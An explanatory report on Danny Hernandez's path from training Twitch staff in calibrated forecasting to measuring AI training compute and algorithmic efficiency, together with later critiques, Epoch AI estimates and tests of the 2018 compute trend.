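# Danny Hernandez on measuring compute and efficiency trends to forecast AI

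## How Hernandez trained forecasters and why he turned to measuring AI

Danny Hernandez is an AI researcher who wrote two studies of computing trends with colleagues at OpenAI. "AI and Compute" (2018) measured how fast the computation used in the largest AI systems had grown, and "AI and Efficiency" (2020) measured how much less computation was needed each year to get the same result. He argued that forecasts about AI should start from measurements like these. He came to AI from outside the field, after teaching employees of a video-game streaming company to put probabilities on their guesses.

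Hernandez started as an analyst at Twitch, where people watch each other play games over the internet. He led the mobile team for a while and became a data scientist, using records of what users did to advise on what to build. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, a long interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he traced his interest in forecasting to a workshop and two books: *How to Measure Anything* by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, and *Superforecasting* by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. After reading them, he felt free to ask product managers what they expected to happen and how likely they thought it was, which he had always wanted to do.

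He went on to advise Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, on training its staff to forecast and attaching forecasts to its grants. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, told him that the most good a forecaster could do was to forecast AI. Hernandez recalled on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), that he offered two days a week and Karnofsky persuaded him to do three. A few months later he was working on "AI and Compute". At OpenAI he was on the Foresight team, mostly former physicists, who studied the science underlying machine learning and the large trends in the field so that researchers, companies and policymakers could plan around them. He later joined Anthropic, another AI developer, and by August 2023 he was working there on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that people would approve of.

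### Calibration training

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance come true. Most people start out overconfident. In a 2016 post about its own forecasting, Open Philanthropy gave a typical example of someone who is right only 70% of the time when claiming 90% confidence.

Ordinary work corrects overconfidence slowly, because a forecast about a product launch takes months to resolve. Hernandez thought someone could need two years of real projects to discover that they were always overconfident, and that most people would give up first. Calibration training is faster because it uses questions whose answers are already known. The trainee gives a probability or a range and immediately sees the right answer. Hernandez said most people become calibrated after two or three hours.

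The usual training questions are trivia, which Hernandez thought appealed only to people who already liked the idea of forecasting. He instead asked about Twitch's own figures, such as the average number of people watching at any one time last year and the share of viewing that came from mobile devices. Employees answered with an 80% confidence interval, a low and a high figure that they were 80% sure the true value lay between. He built the course in a day because he already knew the numbers. About 100 of roughly 1,000 staff took it, and 97% of respondents said they would recommend it to a colleague. In *How our company learned to make better predictions about everything*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Hernandez (2017) wrote that employees were sceptical at first but mostly came round. By then he had trained more than 200 people, and he reported that 96% would recommend the course.

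If someone gives 80% ranges for five questions, four of the ranges should contain the answer. Hernandez's rule of thumb was that fewer than four hits means overconfidence and five means the ranges are too wide. But five questions are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated person gets exactly four hits only 41% of the time, all five 33% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time. Longer training gives a more reliable result, and Hernandez cited Hubbard's estimate that people need about seventy questions.

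The usual check for true/false questions is to compare average confidence with the share of right answers. Suppose a trainee answers ten questions, four at 90% confidence, four at 70% and two at 50%. The average confidence is 74%, so if six answers are right, the trainee is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. Open Philanthropy pointed out that if half of a set of statements are true, a person who answers "true, 50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but conveys no information. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, accounts for this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The person who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09, though both are equally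 well calibrated.

Once people had practised on old figures, Hernandez had them forecast their own projects. Hernandez (2016) set out a one-hour session for this in *Flash Forecasting*. The facilitator asks a project's leader what observable result would count as success, then shrinks that goal until the leader would be surprised to miss it. He found that this level of surprise generally translates to a probability of 60 to 80%. The leader picks a number, writes down why, and hears how often similar projects have succeeded before deciding whether to change it. Hernandez did this with a feature of his own, which let broadcasters show other people's channels automatically while they were offline. He gave a 70% chance that 15% of Twitch's most influential broadcasters would be using it within eight weeks. His colleagues' forecasts ran from 50% to 75%. More than half of those broadcasters eventually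 adopted it, though a single outcome is little evidence of anyone's calibration.

### What the training does, and whether it carries over

Hernandez claimed only that his course took people from no interest in forecasting to being somewhat comfortable with it. The fact that 97% of people would recommend it shows that they liked it, but not that they forecast any better afterwards. To persuade sceptics, he quoted Tetlock's finding that under an hour of instruction could improve forecasts by over 14%. Across four years of Tetlock's geopolitical forecasting tournaments, the gain was 6 to 11%, which is still good for an hour of instruction. However, Tetlock's course taught several reasoning skills besides calibration.

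Hernandez most wanted researchers to find out whether people trained on one subject stay calibrated in another. He imagined an experiment with ten topics in varying orders, to see whether someone calibrated in three could count on being calibrated in the rest.

Psychologists had been finding partial answers for decades. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of eleven sessions. Nearly all the learning came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

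Babadimas, Boras and colleagues tested this more directly in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019). They gave 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates general-knowledge questions, again with 80% ranges, and sent 25 of them feedback on their results with advice on how to improve. In that group, the share of ranges containing the answer rose from 42% to 59%. On petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, no better than among the students who had received no feedback. Because 50% was still above the group's initial 42%, the researchers left open whether some of the skill had carried over, and concluded only that any transfer was well short of complete. The training was a single emailed document, so a longer course might do better.

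Hubbard's commercial course is longer, at three to four hours. Kelly and Mandel tested it on 70 Canadian analysts in their 2024 paper, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true/false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Improvement on one task did not correlate with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mostly taught people to be less sure of themselves, which helps the overconfident and harms everyone else. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general shift towards caution fits both results better than a gain in self-knowledge does.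 Such a shift would also make a course look excellent if it were tested only with ranges.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students each make 52 college football forecasts over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of general training on an app modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, though the researchers called this a proof of concept. In the laboratory, *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reports that eight sessions of feedback on confidence in a visual task also improved people's confidence judgements in a memory task. Better calibration can also change behaviour. In a 2026 study, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people who predicted their own performance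 and then got feedback made better choices about when to set reminders. Predicting without feedback did not significantly reduce their bias.

The largest test of the group conflicts with these findings. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities was bigger and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. A second group also received a score for each answer based on their stated confidence, and a third served as a control. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration, even on the task that people were practising.

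Forecasting skill probably carries over from one subject to another, but only partially at best, and nobody should rely on it. This favours Hernandez's Twitch course, which trained people on the business they would be forecasting. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to get good at forecasting AI by practising on something else.

### From training people to measuring AI

*Flash Forecasting* had already excluded general AI from its scope because it involved low probabilities and long waits. In it, Hernandez advised practising on nearer-term questions in the same field, such as how many citations a particular AI safety paper would get. He considered trying to spread forecasting through companies but decided it would be slow work. Forecasting AI seemed to him easier to make progress on and more important.

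AI forecasting depends heavily on experts, and the experts disagree. Hernandez would restate an expert's view until the expert agreed that he had it basically right. He borrowed the idea from the "ideological Turing test", in which you describe an opponent's position so well that you could pass for a believer. He would then put some weight on each view being correct. If three experts give a development a 5%, 20% and 60% chance, and the forecaster weights their views at 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined forecast is 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20.5%.

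More than half of that figure comes from the expert whom the forecaster trusts least, so the weights matter a great deal, and a forecaster can restate each expert's view accurately without knowing how much weight to give it. A long track record would help set the weights, but urgent decisions rarely leave time to build one. Hernandez argued that a forecaster who really understands an argument can judge it on its merits, and is less likely to regret a decision later because of a point they hadn't fully understood. Gaining that understanding takes hours of experts' time, which they give more readily to people who ask good questions. He thought an AI laboratory was the best place to get that time.

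The public argument about AI remained unsettled even after Hernandez understood the experts. As he saw it, one side said that AI would become the most important technology in the world, while the other talked about what AI could do now and regarded speculation about the future as unscientific. Because the two sides were answering different questions, an outsider could not judge between them. Hernandez still saw this in 2023, when he told Clearer Thinking that people were arguing over how good the current models were, though their uncertainty about the next year or two was often ten to a hundred times as large as their disagreement.

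A measured trend gives both sides the same evidence to examine. It describes what has already happened, and anyone can extend the line and ask what might stop it. Hernandez considered extending a trend one of the most reliable ways to forecast. He also thought it persuaded more people than a forecast from a panel of superforecasters (Tetlock's name for people with unusually good forecasting records), although he found such panels convincing himself. The two methods are compatible, and Koehler remarked to him that a panel would be delighted to have the trend.

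It is hard to find something worth measuring in AI. A company can track revenue and costs, which connect directly to its goals. AI progress has no such clear measures, and Hernandez called it one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure. To choose a topic, he first made the forecast he actually cared about, however hopeless it seemed. Then he asked where his belief came from and looked for the part of it that he could check most easily and learn most from. This led him to measure the inputs to AI progress, such as compute, which are easier to count than ability but don't show how much ability a given amount of input produces.

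### The three inputs

"AI and Compute" named three drivers of progress: computation, data and algorithms. A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on examples, which are the data. The algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for adjusting its numbers. Computation, or compute, is the arithmetic this requires.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It excludes the operations performed each time someone uses the trained model.

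Inputs like these tend to grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so researchers describe them by their doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

Moore's law describes the most famous doubling time. Gordon Moore originally observed growth in the number of components on a chip, but Hernandez used the name for the amount of computation a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years from 1960 until some time in the 2000s. That is growth of about 41% a year, or a factor of 32 in a decade. The pace then seemed to slow for ordinary processors, and in 2020 he was unsure whether it would recover. He still thought it was the most important long-run trend in computing, since somebody in the 1960s who trusted it could have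 foreseen the internet and smartphones. Koehler objected that cheap computation is only part of what it takes to make a smartphone. Hernandez replied that people at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had looked at the trend and worked out what it meant.

Hernandez started with compute. It proved very measurable, though he did not think "AI and Compute" had shown that it mattered more than data or algorithms. He said that with compute well measured, all the uncertainty lay in the other two inputs.

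## Counting the compute used to train AI systems

Hernandez and Dario Amodei wrote "AI and Compute", which OpenAI published in May 2018. They measured the compute used to train a single model because they expected it to correlate more closely with how powerful the best models are than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre would. A company may own far more chips than it can usefully apply to one model.

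### Two ways to count operations

Amodei and Hernandez preferred to count operations from a model's design:

1. Find how many add-multiplies (a multiplication followed by an addition) it takes to run one training example through the model.
2. Multiply by 2, because each add-multiply is two operations.
3. Multiply by 3 to cover the whole of training. Running the example through the model is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's numbers and takes about twice as much arithmetic.
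4. Multiply by the number of examples and by the number of times training goes through all of them.

For a sizeable minority of models, the published details were too thin for this, so they worked from the hardware instead:

1. Multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each.
2. Multiply by the training time.
3. Multiply by the utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice.

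Papers rarely gave the utilisation, so Amodei and Hernandez drew on their own experience and usually assumed 33% for GPUs (graphics processing units, video-game chips that turned out to suit AI) and 17% for ordinary processors.

AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system from the University of Toronto, gave enough information to use both methods. It trained on 1.2 million images, went through them 90 times, and needed 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image:

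1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

It also ran for between five and six days on two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI reported the results as 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Its published inputs multiply to 0.0056 and 0.0057, so the two methods agree slightly more closely than the reported results do.

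The two methods agreed less closely for a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Some estimates also involved guesswork. Google's production translation system had used more data than the version in its paper, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their figure by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. They checked most of their estimates with the researchers who had built the systems, and aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3.

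### A 300,000-fold increase

They applied these methods to 15 systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used the most. It used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. That is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months (OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5). Over the same five years, Moore's law would have given a sixfold increase.

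Training compute grew so fast that errors of a factor of 3 in the estimates hardly affect the doubling time. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high and the one for AlexNet three times too low, the doubling time would still be about four months.

The choice of systems matters more. Amodei and Hernandez tracked the systems that used the most compute, but they also listed several important results that had needed very little. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors trained it in 2017 with 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

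In November 2019, Girish Sastry and other OpenAI researchers added older systems to the analysis, starting with the perceptron of 1959. These estimates were rougher, accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959, in line with Moore's law, until faster growth began around 2012. Booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend.

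Most of the growth after 2012 came from using more chips. Until 2014, most large training runs used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. The chips became only about five times as fast between those two periods. After 2016, researchers found ways to split training across more chips, and Google built chips specifically for AI. Amodei and Hernandez thought better hardware had helped, but that the main cause was researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

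### Objections to the trend

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the growth in compute could continue before it became too expensive. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. If a technology company could spend $20 billion on one project, the trend could last another 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government spent $200 billion, which is 1% of GDP and about the share spent on the Manhattan Project, the trend could last five or six years. Hardware that became a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four more years. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years at most.

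Amodei and Hernandez had already accepted that cost would eventually limit the growth. But they believed the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years.

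Other readers questioned what the trend meant for AI progress. OpenAI had presented it as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, an essay revised in February 2019, Garfinkel pointed out that it could equally be bad news for progress. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised. And if the growth was about to become unaffordable, progress should slow soon. In drug development, people treat fast-rising research spending as a sign of trouble. Garfinkel also noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects, so they are a poor guide to future progress if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

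Garfinkel allowed for one optimistic reading, in which AI needs some particular amount of compute to match human abilities and faster growth gets there sooner. Carey had applied this reasoning to the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years of childhood. Published estimates varied enormously, but the median was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have passed within 3.5 years. Garfinkel thought it very hard to argue convincingly that reaching such an amount would be nearly enough to match human abilities.

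In *AI and Compute*, which has the same title as OpenAI's study, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the cost of the largest training run if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's cloud service. The largest run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of GDP by October 2024, and more than the whole of US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027. The supply of chips would also be a limit, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

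Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, while the trend line implied 20,000.

### A slower estimate from more models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement with 123 systems. They used OpenAI's two methods but chose systems differently. They included systems that, for example, had more than 1,000 citations, were historically important or markedly advanced the state of the art, whether or not they were large for their time. From 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months.

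The difference comes mainly from the choice of models and the longer period. When the researchers looked only at September 2012 to December 2017, close to OpenAI's period, their data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. From then until 2022 it was 4.5 months. Growth over the whole decade was slower than in either part because the fitted line for the later period starts at about a twentieth of the compute where the earlier line ends. A few huge projects, several of them versions of AlphaGo, had pulled up the end of the earlier line.

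Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the largest models as a separate trend. In their view, large companies started this trend in late 2015 by training models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, and OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups. Compute for the large models doubled only about every ten months. However, Sevilla and colleagues had sorted the models by eye before choosing a numerical cut-off to match, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

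Several of them founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that now keeps the main public record of training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI dropped the two groups and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released. It found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, though the size of the slowdown depended on whether it included two versions of AlphaGo. Its current figure, in *Trends in AI*, covers frontier language models and was last updated in November 2026.

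| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large, well-known systems | 2012–2018 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | milestone systems of all sizes | 2012–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
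| Epoch AI | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The later estimates are close even though they cover different models and periods. The 90% interval for the current figure is 4 to 6 times a year.

Spending is still the main cause of the growth. In Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview, Sevilla estimated that the chips used for training had improved by about 35% a year, while compute grew fourfold a year. Because growth rates multiply, their shares are compared using logarithms, which attribute about a fifth of the growth to better chips. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster, contributed a little, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Epoch AI now finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply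 that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is very close to the measured growth.

### Testing the 2018 line

Training compute has grown much more slowly than the 2018 trend line implied. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey gave AlphaGo Zero's size as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The two systems came out almost 93 months apart, enough time for 27 doublings at 3.4 months each. Extending the trend line from AlphaGo Zero gives a run of about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, some 50,000 times the size of Grok 4's. The actual doubling time between the two was about eight months. This report calculated these comparisons from the two training-run figures, and neither OpenAI nor Epoch has published them.

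AlphaGo Zero is an awkward starting point because it was unusually large. Most of its compute went on simulating games to produce training data, and Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and another version, AlphaGo Master, were enough on their own to distort the frontier trend. Epoch's current table of models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure, without explaining the change. But if the trend starts instead from Google's 2016 search for network designs, at 22 petaflop/s-days, the same doubling time still predicts a run about 6,000 times as large as Grok 4's.

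In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov compared newer systems with OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Brockman's five-year expectation had failed. Amodei and Hernandez had claimed only that nobody should be confident the trend would stop, and had warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. Still, anyone who had planned on the trend continuing would have been badly wrong within three years.

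Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the pace was unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. At the same price per operation, a run as large as the 2018 trend predicted would have cost about $25 trillion. Growth slowed but did not stop. Grok 4's cost is close to what Lohn and Musser had calculated for the end of 2021, so spending reached that level about three and a half years late. Training Grok 4 took almost 6 million petaflop/s-days of compute, just short of Carey's median figure for a human childhood.

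Garfinkel's pessimistic reading has been less accurate. Compute growth slowed, as he expected, but AI progress did not. Epoch combines many tests into an index of model capabilities, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Among models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year.

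Epoch's slower growth rate has been more accurate than OpenAI's. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, it would have reached about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Fivefold growth would have brought it to about 1.2 × 10^27. Grok 4's training compute falls between the two. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch fitted its trend to some of the same years.

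### Why Epoch also counts chips

Amodei and Hernandez could rely on published papers. Frontier developers now reveal much less, which Sevilla said made him sad, though he understood why they would keep useful information from competitors. Epoch estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra in two ways, from the chips Google probably had and from the model's test scores. Both estimates were roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Sevilla warned that this could be off by a factor of five.

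To estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, researchers fit a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. This assumes that the new model uses compute about as efficiently as the others. Because these estimates are derived from performance, they are useless for studying how compute affects performance, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from such studies. According to *Estimation*, Epoch's guide to its database, the most reliable entries should be right within a factor of 3, the next group within 10, and the speculative ones within 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the speculative group because its estimate rests on second-hand reports.

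An error of a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth at the current rate. An error that size matters little to a trend that covers a decade, but it makes a change in the past year very hard to detect. In May 2026, Epoch acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so its fivefold figure is better evidence about the years before that point than about 2026.

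Chips are harder to hide, because their makers report sales and data centres need power supplies and buildings that outsiders can see. Epoch AI now tracks chip sales, who owns the chips and, since September 2026, who uses them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing capacity in units of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch used the electrical power OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres to estimate that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 90% range was 1.25 to 2.2 million, much narrower than the range for a model whose developer reveals nothing. Google DeepMind's range was wider, at 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

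But a company's total capacity is the kind of number that Amodei and Hernandez chose not to use in 2018. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. These other uses may also limit the size of the largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate from Epoch's Josh You that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so it would likely have had to use around half of them for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible."

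Counting chips helps estimate how long the growth can last. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than the compute in frontier training runs. Leading developers can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Carey had also seen this as the only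 way for the 2018 trend to last much beyond a decade.

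## Measuring how much less compute the same result needs

A count of training compute doesn't measure how efficiently researchers use it. A better algorithm can reach the same result with fewer operations, and Hernandez's second study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), measured how many fewer. Gains in accuracy, the usual measure of progress, are hard to compare, and a model may be more accurate only because it used more compute. For older problems, such as sorting a list, computer scientists fix the task and count the operations each algorithm needs. Hernandez and Brown did the same for AI. OpenAI published their summary of the paper as "AI and Efficiency".

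### Retraining newer designs to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their fixed result. This was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained designs published after AlexNet from scratch on the same pictures, mostly using public code, until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the training compute for each design as in "AI and Compute", by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs, or passes through all the pictures.

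AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion add-multiplies per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its creators. The number of images is the same for both, so it cancels out:

(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

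The gain has two parts, fewer epochs and cheaper epochs. These are the designs that held the record at some point:

| Design | Year | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
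| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more compute per epoch than AlexNet but needed far fewer epochs. ShuffleNet greatly reduced the compute per epoch. EfficientNet used almost three times as much compute per epoch as ShuffleNet but needed only a fifth as many epochs.

Hernandez and Brown credited the drop in compute to several inventions, including networks with fewer connections, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, and automated searches for better designs, but they did not measure how much each contributed. They counted only the compute used in the final training run, excluding any used to search for the design.

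They found a similar rate for a harder target on the same test. Matching ResNet-50, a 2015 design with 92.9% accuracy, took a tenth of the compute four years later, a doubling time of 17 months. Other tasks improved faster. On English-to-French translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system called Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through its training:

4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

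That is a 61-fold gain in three years, or a doubling every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute about a year later. In the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its program to the same skill with a fifth of the compute two months after the original beat the world champions.

The Go and Dota results are poor evidence of the long-run rate of efficiency gains. Each came mostly from one research group improving its own system over a short period. The first Dota program also trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, which accounts for some of the extra compute it used.

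### How reliable the 44-fold figure is

Small training choices greatly affect the measured efficiency. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters, and researchers lower it during training. At first, many of the models matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, though it made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. A factor of four is two doublings, or almost three years of progress at the measured rate.

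The measured gain also depends on the exact accuracy target. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62 and needed the other 28 epochs to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at epoch 62, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. The doubling time would have changed less, from 16 months to about 18.

Hernandez and Brown still thought 44-fold was too low. Their count started at AlexNet, so it left out the gain from AlexNet itself, which did something no earlier system could do with a practical amount of compute. They suggested that the first arrival of a capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. For example, scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Their other reason was that nobody had tuned the later designs to reach AlexNet's accuracy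 with as little compute as possible. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the measure was more trustworthy because researchers had not been trying to improve it.

The argument about first arrivals is reasonable, but the factors of 100 and 1,000 are illustrations that nobody had measured. The argument also doesn't make 44-fold a minimum for AI as a whole, because Hernandez and Brown had studied tasks that attracted heavy investment and showed obvious progress. They did not know whether other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning, had improved as quickly.

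Such a long run of gains had a precedent. Commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a type of planning and scheduling problem, had doubled in speed every 13 months for about 20 years on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that the head of a company that sold the software had designed the test behind this figure.

### Effective compute

When researchers have more compute and each unit of it achieves more, the two gains multiply. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. OpenAI compared this to adjusting money for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

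The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, and efficiency had risen 25-fold:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

The 25-fold gain comes from ShuffleNet v2. Hernandez and Brown used that figure because their compute data ended in 2018, a year before EfficientNet raised the gain to 44-fold. Hernandez also gave the 25-fold figure in his 2020 interview, so the interview and the paper seem to disagree.

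The product refers to a hypothetical case in which researchers kept the methods of 2012 and only scaled them up, with larger models, more data and some tuning. To match the largest systems of 2018, they would have needed about 25 times as much compute as those systems used.

Koehler asked how Hernandez could consider the two effects similar in size when algorithms had improved by a factor of 25 and compute had grown by a factor of 300,000. Hernandez replied that 25 was a lower bound, and that because the factors multiply, doubling either has the same effect. Compute had doubled about 18 times and algorithmic efficiency between four and five times. "AI and Compute" had led him to think that compute was the main driver of progress and that the necessary algorithms were more or less already available. After the second study, he thought any model that included only one of the two was bound to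 fail.

The multiplication works only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is a large assumption. Hernandez and Brown measured the 25-fold gain on small image models and applied it to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

### Language models and the problem of scale

Language models made it possible to test that assumption because their performance follows scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's performance from its compute, size or data. Hernandez and Brown had suggested using these curves to estimate how much compute an old design would need to match a new one, since training the old design might cost too much.

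In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to 231 language models, using their training compute, release dates and how well they predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval, 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. It warned that the contributions of scale and algorithms are hard to separate because both had grown together, and that how much a new algorithm helps depends on the size of the model.

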